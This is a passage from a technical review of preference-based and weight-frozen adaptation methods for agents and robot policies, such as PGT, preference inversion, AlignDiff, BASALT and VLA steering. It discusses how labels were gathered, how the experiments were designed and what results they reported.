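Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so at their pace one person would need between 42 and 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons. OPPO still works with fewer comparisons, though its total score on the three Hopper datasets fell from 283.1 to 254.2 with 1,000 and to 250.9 with 500. Most of the loss was on medium-replay, where the score fell from 88.9 to 60.4 with 1,000 comparisons and to 68.5 with 500. The performance of Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned method fell by only about 10 per cent when they cut the comparisons from 2,000 to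 200.

Kang and colleagues also used public labels from people familiar with robotic tasks. On four Hopper and Walker datasets, OPPO scored 382.2 in total, compared with 334.9 for a method with a learned reward. Most of the difference came from one Hopper dataset on which the other method was erratic.

The pattern was clearer with a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object or move a can. OPPO scored 75.3 and the learned reward 69.7 on can recordings made by one skilled operator. On can recordings made by several operators of mixed skill, the scores were 86.7 and 50.5. Comparisons may help OPPO more when the recordings differ more in quality.

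Human labels and scripted ones, which are computed from the reward, can lead to different results. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy directly on 100 to 500 human comparisons per task. When they switched to scripted labels, their own method performed similarly, but one baseline became much worse. They conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. In another test, a baseline trained on 200 comparisons learned to stand still.

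The labelling protocol defined the desired behaviour in advance, such as keeping Hopper balanced and preventing it from falling, and the human labellers applied that definition rather than their personal taste. The simulator's reward then determined the final scores. So the experiments tested whether a method can learn a shared criterion from human answers, but not whether it can learn what one person likes.

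Reusing comparisons from other tasks can also save labels. *PrefO2O* (2026) describes an encoder that represents the difference between two trajectories instead of the quality of each. The method learns this representation from recorded preferences on several source tasks and transfers it to a new task, where the agent learns by acting.

### Preference inversion: fitting a vector to one person

*Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies personal preferences. The agent is a diffusion planner, which generates a whole sequence of states and actions at once. In training, a program adds random noise to a recorded trajectory, and the planner's network learns to predict the noise. To create a new trajectory, the planner starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts.

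During pretraining, which uses no rewards, the planner also receives a vector of 16 numbers between 0 and 1. An encoder computes this vector from the full recording, with a mask that hides the stretch the planner has to generate. Similar trajectories tend to get similar vectors. The researchers call the vector a preference latent embedding, although it does not yet contain any information about preferences.

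They then freeze the planner and fit two new vectors to a user's comparisons, z_w for the winners and z_l for the losers. They call this step preference inversion, and its loss is:

L(z_w, z_l) = E[‖ε − ε_θ(τ_w, z_w, k)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_l, z_l, k)‖²]

In this formula, τ_w is a winning trajectory and τ_l is a losing one, both after k steps of added noise. ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the planner's prediction of it. Training therefore fits each vector to help the planner reconstruct one group of trajectories.

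This loss does not compare the two trajectories in a pair, so pairing the winners with different losers would leave it unchanged. The first term only rewards imitating winners. In randomly chosen pairs, a winner is on average only at the 67th percentile of the recordings, so imitation alone targets good behaviour but not the best.

The contrast between winners and losers enters only when the planner generates a trajectory:

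prediction = ε_θ(τ, z_w, k) + u · [ε_θ(τ, z_w, k) − ε_θ(τ, z_l, k)]

The planner then strengthens the effect of the vectors with the same kind of guidance as STEVE-1. The best value of u was only 0.02, so if the planner predicts 2 with the winners' vector and 1 with the losers' vector, the result is 2.02. Including the losers in this way improved scores by 1 to 3 per cent, and it helped more when there were few comparisons.

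Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from imitation, which had made GROOT worse on three of four tasks. The two agents' different starting points may explain this. GROOT's initial goal already described the task, so imitating its successful attempts added little. The diffusion planner started with a random vector and a mixture of good and bad recordings, so it could learn which kind to favour just by imitating the good ones.

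### Few comparisons and three users

Ng and colleagues first tested the method on six D4RL datasets, with a program choosing the trajectory segment with the higher reward. They compared it with three other ways to adapt a pretrained planner:

- a Bradley–Terry reward model that steers the planner during generation, as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)
- full fine-tuning with DPO
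- LoRA

Each method received 10, 25, 50 or 100 comparisons and 5,000 training updates. Preference inversion did best overall, and its advantage grew as the number of comparisons fell. It improved on the unadapted planner even with 10 comparisons, while the other three methods often made the planner worse when they had few comparisons. Fifty comparisons were generally enough, except on one Hopper dataset that needed 100. A person could make 100 comparisons in five to eight minutes at the pace of Christiano's contractors.

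The frozen planner also made the method less sensitive to when training stopped. Fine-tuned planners got worse after 5,000 updates and deteriorated rapidly after 30,000. Preference inversion dropped slightly at 15,000 updates and then remained stable.

For the personal test, the researchers pretrained the planner on 750 high-reward Walker recordings that showed different ways of moving. Three users each compared 100 pairs and wrote down what they were looking for. User A wanted the back leg to swing up high and the body to lean forward, user B wanted an upright body with the back leg at 45 degrees, and user C wanted "gentle hopping with moderately fast strides".

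The users then saw trajectories from preference inversion and the two best baselines, and chose the ones closest to their criteria. Preference inversion received "the vast majority of votes". This is better evidence about preferences than a simulator's score, because the people who made the comparisons also judged the results, and no general measure of performance could have distinguished the three styles.

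Three users are too few to show how often the method works. They were also told to apply a consistent rule that each could state in a sentence, whereas many people's preferences are vaguer or change as they watch. A further control would be to show user A trajectories generated with user B's vector. If A liked them just as much, the votes would reflect smoother movement in general rather than A's own taste.

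### AlignDiff: attributes with names

When a vector is fitted by preference inversion, its user can't tell what any of its 16 numbers does. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives its diffusion planner an input that people can read. For Walker, the input consists of speed, stride length, torso height, a preference for the left or right leg, and "humanness", or similarity to human movement. A user can ask for a speed of 0.9 and a torso height of 0.3, and leave the other attributes open.

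One hundred paid crowdworkers labeled 4,000 pairs of three-second clips for each body. They judged which clip showed more of each attribute, not which one they liked better. A network fitted to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model assigns every recording a strength between 0 and 1 on each attribute. The planner learns to generate trajectories with given strengths, and when it acts, the same network selects the candidate closest to the requested strengths.

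To test whether people could recognize the differences, 424 evaluators tried to put sets of three videos in order, with one attribute set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They sorted 85 per cent of the sets correctly when the planner had learned from human labels, and 74 per cent when a program had produced the labels from physical measurements. The best of the three other methods reached 25 per cent with human labels, while random ordering would be right 17 per cent of the time.

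The ranking was reversed on the automatic measure, which is the agreement between the requested strengths and those the network assigned. Human labels scored 0.465 and scripted ones 0.525. Each figure comes from a different network, trained on its own labels, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show that behaviour can agree more closely with a learned measure without being easier for people to recognize.

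With named attributes, a user who changes their mind can adjust a setting without making new comparisons. In one demonstration, a person guided Walker across gaps and past obstacles by changing its speed, stride and torso height, although the planner had trained only on ordinary locomotion. The attribute labels can also be reused. On Hopper, reducing the number of labels from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the automatic score by 1 per cent, while reducing it to 500 lowered the score by 16 per cent.

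On the other hand, users can ask only for attributes the designers thought of. AlignDiff has no setting for a rear leg at 45 degrees, whereas preference inversion could learn this from user B's choices. A setting's name can also mislead. Workers were instructed to give a lower stride rating when Walker fell, shook or stood unsteadily, so the "stride" setting partly reflects stability.

### From simulated bodies to open worlds

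Trajectories are easy to collect and score in large numbers in Hopper and Walker. But almost all D4RL recordings from these environments show the agent moving forward, so the learned vector has to distinguish good running from bad running, or one gait from another. In Minecraft, the goal must also determine whether the agent walks to a tree or a sheep, and keep it on that task while the scene changes.

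The experiments with simulated bodies also involve no irrelevant scenery, because the policies receive measurements such as joint angles. GROOT's encoder receives video, which also shows the landscape and the weather, so an offline method that separates running styles well could still confuse a task with the landscape in its recordings. The D4RL experiments test the agent in the same simulation that produced the recordings, so they include nothing like PGT's unseen scenarios.

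Short clips are suitable for judging a gait, which is visible within three seconds. But someone who wants an agent to get wood without damaging a village may have to watch an entire attempt before seeing any damage.

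## Experiments in which people judge the agent

Zhao and colleagues tested PGT on human judgements only once, with the SkillForge task of climbing a hill. The agent should jump up the slope step by step, and the game records no reward for doing so. People sorted GROOT's attempts into 40 preferred and 40 rejected ones, far fewer than the 180 of each that the researchers used elsewhere, because labelling takes labour. After tuning, people ranked recordings of the original GROOT, a copy with all its weights fine-tuned, and GROOT with the tuned goal. The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings:

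| Scenarios | Original goal | Full fine-tuning | PGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 24.8 ± 0.89 | 25.4 ± 0.91 | 26.0 ± 0.91 |
| Unseen | 25.1 ± 1.19 | 25.0 ± 1.18 | 26.0 ± 1.23 |

TrueSkill is a rating system for games that estimates skill from wins and losses, as Elo does, but describes each player's skill with a bell curve. The mean μ is the best estimate, and the standard deviation σ, shown after the ± sign, is the remaining uncertainty. By default every player starts with a mean of 25, as did every method in *RAT* (2024), a study of language models that also used TrueSkill. Only differences between ratings matter, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a rating near 25 means that an agent is about average among those compared, regardless of how well it climbs.

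The chance that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ turns a standardized difference into a probability, and s measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. With the usual setting of s = 4.17, the gap of 1.2 between PGT and the original goal means that a judge would prefer the tuned agent about 58 per cent of the time.

Even this small advantage is uncertain. If the errors in the ratings are independent, PGT has about an 83 per cent chance of really being better than the original goal in the training scenarios, and about a 68 per cent chance of really being better than full fine-tuning. In the unseen scenarios, both chances are close to 70 per cent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence in the ranking "is not high". They do not report how many people judged the recordings, or whether the same people had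 labelled the training attempts.

Climbing a hill is also a weak test of subjective preferences, because a program could rank most attempts by the height the agent gained. Larger studies have used people's judgements in game-like 3D worlds, but none of them tuned only a goal vector.

### BASALT: Minecraft tasks without a reward

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) was a Minecraft competition that ran in 2021 and 2022. Its tasks were to find a cave, to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to pen animals beside a village house, and to build a new house in the style of a village. In the last two tasks, the agent also had to leave the village unharmed. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the proposal for the contest, explains that the organizers chose tasks whose reward functions they expected to be hard to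 write. The organizers gave the teams a short description of each task and recordings of human players, and the judges worked from the same descriptions.

In the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition, contractors watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and decided which had done better. The organizers needed thousands of these comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. Even so, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the top three teams were so close that a second evaluation might have changed their order.

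None of those three teams used new human judgements to train its agent. The winner, KAIROS, combined hand-written routines with a navigation policy learned from demonstrations. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons, but a program supplied the labels. It always ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, yet training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team suspected that the labels contained too little information about the task. A model can learn to distinguish skilled play from clumsy play without learning to recognise a waterfall, so predicting preferences accurately does not guarantee better behaviour.

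For 2022, the organizers provided VPT as a starting point and recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports normalized TrueSkill scores, some of which appear below. The baseline is a version of VPT trained to imitate the human recordings.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
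|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two human players | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp led largely because its agent relied on human knowledge written as code. The agent used trained networks to recognize targets such as caves and animals, but built the house by running fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors.

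KAIROS returned with a new method, which this time learned from people's preferences. During training, people compared videos of the agent, and a reward model fitted to their answers guided the agent alongside the human demonstrations. The agent scored about the same as the imitation baseline. This shows that adding human preferences to a capable Minecraft policy does not always improve it, but it is weak evidence of what more feedback could achieve, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for all four tasks.

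The judges also answered several specific questions about each pair of videos, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the answers as a dataset in *BEDD*. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but the judges rated it much lower than them on its choice of location and the quality of its picture. A success rate would not have shown this difference. The questions also help to check the judges, since an agent that acts at random should score badly on everything except avoiding harm.

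### Marking progress in a simulated house

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team collected far more feedback for an agent in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the agent has to respond by moving objects or speaking. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, decided against asking people to compare two episodes. Each five-minute episode had its own room, conversation and tasks, so two episodes would often have been too different to compare meaningfully.

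Raters instead watched one recording and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. When a setter asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, for example, raters gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the roll and a negative mark when it dropped the roll on the floor. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

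The researchers treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. Their reward model estimates a utility U for everything that has happened up to a given time. For a positive mark between times t₁ and t₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

and for a negative mark the two utilities change places. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied within a single trajectory. The reward for each step is then the change in U during that step. To make the model pay attention to the instruction, the researchers also created negative examples by pairing recordings with the wrong instruction or the wrong spoken answer.

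The researchers started with an agent that had learned by imitation, then trained it further with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning on this reward. In the final test, people gave the agent instructions live and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded in 89 per cent of interactions, which is 93 per cent of the rate for human players and significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. On a tower-building task, the researchers collected fresh feedback on the improved agent and trained it again, after which it scored higher than human players.

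Another comparison is directly relevant to PGT's reward-ranked pairs. The researchers trained a version of the agent on six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour, with a program providing the reward. The agent did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged it on requests from real interactions, so a high score from the program did not predict people's judgements. The reward was not necessarily wrong, because the six tasks also had formulaic instructions and much less variety than people's own requests.

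PGT's loss credits every action in a winning attempt. Marks within an episode would help with this weakness because they show roughly when the agent did something right. But Abramson and colleagues point out that raters tend to judge what is happening at the moment. An agent trained on such marks may avoid a step that the task requires if it looks like a setback.

### Choosing one of three routes in a console game

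In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied a situation closer to PGT's, in which an agent can already do several things and its designer wants only one of them. In the team game *Bleeding Edge*, players begin on a small island and run to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto the main island. An agent trained on 9,875 hours of human play reached a jumppad in 56 per cent of attempts. Training it further to imitate 300 successful recordings raised this to 89 per cent, spread across all three jumppads. The team then used preferences to make the agent choose a particular one.

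In this study a program, not a person, compared the agent's attempts. It ranked attempts that reached the chosen jumppad highest, then those that reached another jumppad, then those that reached none. Within each group it ranked faster attempts higher. A reward model trained on about 100 of these comparisons ordered more than 90 per cent of unseen pairs correctly. The researchers estimate that a person could label that many pairs in less than an hour, though human labels would contain more errors.

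The number of comparisons can overstate both the human effort and the variety of the data, because the program compared every attempt in a set with every other. For example, 15 attempts produce 105 comparisons, but nobody would have to watch 105 pairs of videos, and the reward model learns from only 15 different recordings. Similarly, PGT gets up to 1,600 pairs from 40 good and 40 bad attempts.

With this reward, reinforcement learning made the agent choose the left jumppad consistently after about a day of play. The agent reached the right jumppad only about 40 per cent of the time. Only 1 per cent of the earlier attempts that reached the right jumppad had begun at the starting points on the right-hand side, so the agent had almost no successful behaviour to reinforce in half of its attempts. Training the agent to imitate the best 20 per cent of recordings, and then applying reinforcement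 learning, solved the problem.

The uneven recordings also skewed some of the reward models. Most successful runs to the right jumppad came from a single starting point at the bottom left. Models without the agent's own learned features appear to have learned to prefer short runs from that point, and their accuracy fell to around 20 per cent with more comparisons. A goal vector tuned on such recordings could pick up a similar accidental preference. Collecting attempts from every starting point and checking each point's results separately would reveal it.

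### Later results on BASALT

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports new BASALT results for an agent called Mirror. A video model generates the next frames of a successful attempt, and a second network predicts the keys and mouse movements that would produce them. The video model learned from human recordings of each task. The second network learned by trying to follow the generated videos, without human judgements or rewards. Mirror found a cave in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent for people, and made a waterfall in 36 per cent.

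No agent that relied on learned behaviour completed the animal pen or the house. GoUp's scripted agent built a house in 91 per cent of attempts, although in 2022 human judges had rated its houses far below those of human players. The new evaluation measured success rates, not whether Mirror's waterfalls were beautiful or its pictures scenic. The rates appear to come from only 11 attempts per task, so 82 per cent would be nine successes.

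Ryu and colleagues also tested GROOT and STEVE-1, which makes their results relevant to PGT. Both policies found a cave in 45 per cent of attempts and failed every attempt at the other three tasks. PGT could work with the cave task, where good and bad attempts are both common. With these policies, it would probably achieve little on the house task, however many people judged the attempts.

### Labels from people, games and models

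Unlike a game's reward, human labels take time, mainly depending on the length of the recording. The 3,049 comparisons in the BASALT dataset took 273 hours, or 5.4 minutes each, including the written reasons and additional questions. Christiano's contractors were much faster because their clips were short. Attempts in PGT's tests are also short, lasting at most 200 steps, or ten seconds. Watching 360 ten-second attempts would take an hour.

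People also make mistakes and lose interest. The BASALT organizers accepted only experienced Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test on Minecraft, and still discarded 417 answers, about 12 per cent of the total. They required a written reason for each choice, which helped them find the bad answers. Of the answers they kept, between 28 and 44 per cent were draws, depending on the task. Draws had made up 80 per cent of answers in 2021, when the agents were worse and different people judged them.

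Since then, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models as judges. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with PGT, introduced such a judge for Minecraft. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4o writes criteria for a task, then applies them to frames from the recording to score six aspects of the attempt, including progress and creativity. Its judgements matched those of experienced players in 91.5 per cent of the 236 pairs that remained after filtering, so agreement on an unfiltered set could be lower. The judge was 8.1 times as cost-effective as human labelling.

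A model judge can also reward the wrong behavior. In one simulated environment in *RobotArena ∞* (2025), the judge gave its highest scores to a robot policy that only lowered its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be in the way. Other policies explored more actively but failed, and received lower scores. A preference method trained on these labels would learn to lower the arm. A game's reward also counts such lucky successes, but a person watching the video might notice the coincidence.

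Two studies compare newer models with human judges, but they use finished 3D designs rather than recordings of behaviour. In *Code4Scene* (2026), the model matched an individual person's preference 79 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. The best model in *BlenderWorld* (2026) matched the majority of three reviewers in 83 per cent of cases. These models are therefore about as reliable as a single human rater for this kind of material. They could plausibly judge how a finished house looks, but a picture of it wouldn't show whether the agent had demolished another house for the wood.

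Agreement is much higher when the aim is to rank agents. *BrickBench* (2026) tested agents that design toy-brick models, and collected 4,080 judgements from 102 people. The judging model's ranking matched the human one for 34 of 36 pairs of agents, because errors on individual designs tend to average out. Training labels for PGT are harder to get right because they have to distinguish attempts by the same agent, which may differ only slightly. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) found that automatic scores agreed less with people when two designs were close in quality, so a model that ranks agents correctly may still be a poor source of preference pairs.

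### What a proper human test would need

A convincing test of PGT would use a task where what people want differs from anything the game counts. Hill climbing could work if the judges cared about how the agent climbs as well as how high it gets, perhaps preferring that it climb steadily and avoid dangerous drops. The recordings would then have to include attempts in which height and safety conflict.

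Several people should label each attempt independently. If two raters agree 81 per cent of the time, as in *Code4Scene*, and their disagreements are independent mistakes about a shared standard, each rater is right about 89 per cent of the time, and the majority of three about 97 per cent. If they disagree because they want different things, a majority vote would hide the difference, so the researchers should publish the individual answers and tune separate vectors for groups with different wishes.

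Other people should judge the result by watching new attempts in unseen scenarios, in random order, without knowing which agent made them. BASALT's fixed test worlds and separate questions about each aspect of a task would be useful. The judges would need about 300 decisive comparisons between two agents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 58 per cent preference. If a third of the answers were draws, they would need 450 comparisons in total, or two and a half hours of watching ten-second clips. The researchers should also repeat the tuning with different attempts and raters, because more judgements of a single vector would not measure how reliably the method finds a good one.

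The most informative experiment would compare a vector tuned on human labels with one tuned on height alone, using the same number of attempts for each. Comparing the first vector only with the original goal could not show whether an improvement came from the human labels or from better climbing in general. If the new judges preferred the agent using the vector tuned on human labels even when both agents climbed equally high, that vector would have captured something people wanted that height does not measure.

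## Experiments with robot policies

Zhao and colleagues designed PGT for agents with a latent goal, but they also tried it on OpenVLA, a robot policy that takes its instruction as a sequence of word embeddings. Because a program checked whether the simulated arm had completed each task, this experiment, like most of the Minecraft ones, tests the optimization, not whether a tuned goal captures what a person wants.

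### PGT on LIBERO-goal

LIBERO-goal is a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks with the same objects, so the policy depends on the instruction to determine which task to do. For each task, the researchers turned the benchmark's standard instruction into word embeddings and ran the policy until they had recorded ten successes and ten failures. They ranked every success above every failure, which gives up to 100 preference pairs from 20 recordings. They then minimized PGT's loss by changing only the embeddings.

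The loss is easy to compute for OpenVLA because the model outputs movements as tokens and gives each token a probability. But an eight-token instruction has about 33,000 numbers to tune, 4,096 per embedding, compared with GROOT's 512, and 20 recordings constrain them only loosely. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousandth of the value in Minecraft, so the tuned embeddings probably stayed close to those of the original words.

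Zhao and colleagues compared PGT with the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-goal and with two methods that train the policy further. VLA-RL uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRAPE uses preferences. According to their chart, PGT had a higher success rate than VLA-RL with less data, and it matched GRAPE. They also report improvements on tasks where OpenVLA already succeeded often. They give no table of success rates and do not say how many test attempts they ran, so the size and reliability of these gains are hard to judge.

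### Preferences that change the weights

GRAPE learns from preferences between whole trajectories and builds on DPO, as PGT does, but it changes the policy's weights θ and leaves the instruction u alone. In a DPO loss of this kind, the log-ratio for a trajectory is

Σₜ log[π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, u) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ, u)]

In PGT, the two probabilities in the ratio come from the same network with different goals, while here they come from different networks with the same instruction. Changing the weights can teach a policy movements that no instruction would have elicited before, but it can also alter how the policy performs other tasks.

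If PGT does match GRAPE, then improving the input helped about as much as improving the weights on these tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate that choice, though, because the methods also rank trajectories differently. Zhao and colleagues simply rank successes above failures, which they describe as much simpler than GRAPE's ranking. Training OpenVLA's weights on PGT's 20 recordings would be a cleaner test. Changing the scenes after training would also help, since PGT's advantage over full fine-tuning in Minecraft appeared only in unseen scenarios.

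Success labels also leave out style. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) studied people's preferences about how a real two-armed robot folds clothes. The study covered three kinds of garment, with three ways of folding each. For each preference, it started from a policy that already knew another way to fold the garment and trained it on 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one.

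Their robot used a diffusion policy, which generates movements in the same way as Ng and colleagues' planner and doesn't readily provide the probabilities that DPO needs. The usual substitute is the network's error e in predicting the noise added to a recorded movement:

margin = [e_ref(winner) − e(winner)] − [e_ref(loser) − e(loser)]

If training lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.6 on the wanted fold and raises it from 1.0 to 1.1 on the unwanted one, the margin is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Moletta and colleagues compared several losses based on such errors, including a new one that gives more weight to wanted and unwanted examples that look alike. They report that preference training produced the wanted folds more successfully than ordinary fine-tuning, and from fewer demonstrations.

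The choice between folding styles is closer to a personal preference than the labels in LIBERO-goal are, because both styles can be acceptable. However, people demonstrated the folds instead of comparing the robot's own attempts, and each preference required training a separate policy. In principle, one could use the same margin to tune only an input vector.

### Rewards, demonstrations and predictions as signals

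Several 2026 studies also adapt a robot policy without changing its weights, but use signals other than preferences. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to find better wording for the robot's instructions. A language model looks at the scene and rewrites the user's instruction. For example, it turned a request to put a carrot on the "sunrise icon" into one that mentions a white card with a yellow sun symbol.

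To train the language model, the researchers let it write several commands for the same scene and ran the frozen policy once with each. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, then scores each command relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If three of eight commands lead to success, those three each get an advantage of 1.29 and the others each get −0.77. Training makes the successful commands more probable. This resembles learning from preferences between attempts, but it uses the size of the reward and requires new attempts throughout training. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the language model learns nothing. PGT likewise has no pairs to learn from when every attempt fails.

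Shodiev and colleagues tested the method on VL-Think, where a robot has to place an object on the card showing a particular symbol. The average success rate rose from 24.4 to 63.9 per cent for OpenVLA and from 18.3 to 40.0 per cent for π0, another vision-language-action model. Before reward training, the same language model with the same guidelines reached 34.6 per cent with OpenVLA and 20.8 per cent with π0, so most of the improvement came from learning which commands worked.

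A rewritten sentence can also work with a different policy, whereas OpenVLA's tuned embeddings work only with OpenVLA. A language model trained with π0 in simulation raised another frozen policy's successes on a physical arm from 26 to 38 out of 50. The gripper only had to reach a region above the right object, so this tested object selection, not complete manipulation.

*Your Model Already Knows* used demonstrations to train a soft prompt for π0.5, a VLA with two parts.

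*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) is mainly about recognizing objects in images, but it includes three simulated kitchen tasks with ten demonstrations each. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, generates the movements. The action expert uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a short sequence of commands in several steps.

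Eight learned vectors in the vision-language model's input had no useful effect. On a task that involved moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without them and in 1 of 60 with them. These vectors can influence the robot's movements only through what the action expert takes from the vision-language model. The researchers then trained 16 vectors in the vision-language model's input and another 16 in the action expert's input. Successes rose from 3 to 14 of 60 on the cabinet task and from 3 to 19 of 60 on turning on a tap. LoRA, applied to the vision-language model with 400 times as many trained parameters, succeeded in 14 attempts on the cabinet task and 13 on the tap task.

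In *TTT-VLA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the policy π0.5 to a new environment without rewards or demonstrations. They first retrained it with an additional input, a latent prompt, and had it also predict the position of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. At test time, they recorded the robot in the new environment and adjusted only the latent prompt to improve these predictions. The robot's own measurements provide the correct answers, so nobody has to judge the attempts.

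On four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm, average success rose from 51.1 to 63.5 per cent when the researchers added the latent prompt during training, and to 67.4 per cent after the adjustment at test time. Most of the gain came before the policy was frozen. Chance could explain the final gain of 3.9 percentage points, which was measured over 800 attempts, but average success also rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points in the three other sets of tests.

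Zhang and colleagues found that the adjustment usually corrected a few important decisions. In one example, the arm had grasped a carrot but kept pushing down towards the table, and after the adjustment it lifted the carrot instead. Better state predictions may help a policy detect that it has grasped something, but they don't indicate which of two successful behaviours a user would prefer.

### Steering the movement

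Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, leave the instruction unchanged and intervene where the policy generates its movements. Their method addresses cases in which a policy can grasp an object but reaches for the wrong one. They add learned vectors, called steering directions, to the action expert's internal representation h at every step of flow matching:

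h ← h + Σₖ αₖbₖ

Each bₖ is a direction, and αₖ is its strength. The researchers learned 64 directions from existing demonstrations without labels. A contrastive objective favoured directions that each changed the policy's predictions consistently across scenes and differently from the other directions. The researchers then measured how far each direction moved the gripper.

During use, a person or a vision-language model specifies a target position, for example by clicking on an object in the camera image. If the gripper needs to end up 6 cm farther left, and one direction moves it 4 cm left at strength 1, the simpler version of the method uses that direction at strength 1.5. The more accurate version adjusts the strengths of all 64 directions by gradient descent.

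Steering raised π0.5's success rate from 5.3 to 20.6 per cent on 62 difficult simulated tasks. On a real arm, it raised the policy's score from 32 to 79 per cent, with partial successes counted as half. Part of the gain comes from information about the target, which the unsteered policy did not receive. A simple controller that moved the gripper straight towards the target, then returned control to the policy, achieved a success rate of 16.7 per cent on the 62 tasks. But on a broader benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, that controller reduced the success rate from 58.9 to 36.6 per cent, while steering raised it to 63.8 per cent.

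The table compares what each method adapts while the policy's weights stay fixed. Only PGT uses preferences.

| Method | What changes | Signal | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGT | Embeddings of the instruction | Preferences for successes over failures | Above VLA-RL, level with GRAPE |
| VLA Grounder | Wording of the instruction | Reward for completing the task | 24% to 64% (OpenVLA) |
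| Soft prompts | Vectors added to both parts of π0.5 | Ten demonstrations per task | 5% to 23% and 32%, but 30% to 22% on a third task |
| TTT-VLA | Latent prompt | Prediction of the robot's state | 64% to 67% at test time |
| Steering directions | Strengths of vectors added to the action representation | Target position | 5% to 21% on difficult tasks |

### Does tuning help a policy that is already good?

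Zhao and colleagues report gains even where OpenVLA already did well. They found the same in Minecraft, where PGT raised GROOT's success rate from 77.4 to 85.8 per cent on the task where it was initially highest. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, however, the soft prompt reduced π0.5's success rate on the third kitchen task, opening a drawer, from 30.0 to 21.7 per cent. The paper concludes that a soft prompt overrides the policy's behaviour, which helps when the policy almost always fails but does harm when it is competent.

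The evidence that the prompt did harm is weak. Successes fell from 18 to 13 in 60 attempts, which could easily be chance, and the original policy was hardly competent, since it failed 70 per cent of the time. The evidence is clearer that the prompt failed to help where other training could, because LoRA raised the success rate to at least 66.7 per cent with the same ten demonstrations.

The training signal may explain part of the disagreement. PGT contrasts the policy's own successes with its failures, whereas the soft prompt was trained only to imitate demonstrations, including any habits unrelated to opening the drawer. Imitation also did worse than preferences when Zhao and colleagues tuned GROOT's goal vector both ways. But imitation can't fully explain the drawer result, since LoRA was trained on the same demonstrations.

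The starting points also differed. PGT began with an instruction that OpenVLA already understood and changed it in very small steps. The soft prompt's vectors in the action expert began as random numbers, so they could disturb the policy before training had made them useful. The researchers also used a high learning rate. When they stopped after 750 training steps instead of 2,000, success on the drawer task was 45.0 per cent, above the original 30.0. They chose this stopping point using one of the three sets of test scenes, so the figure may be somewhat too high. Still, it suggests that the size of the change matters as well as the policy's initial skill.

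The study's image-recognition tests support this. On a benchmark where the model started with a strong score of 22.4, a prompt of one learned vector raised the score to 25.7, but a prompt of three lowered it to 20.7.

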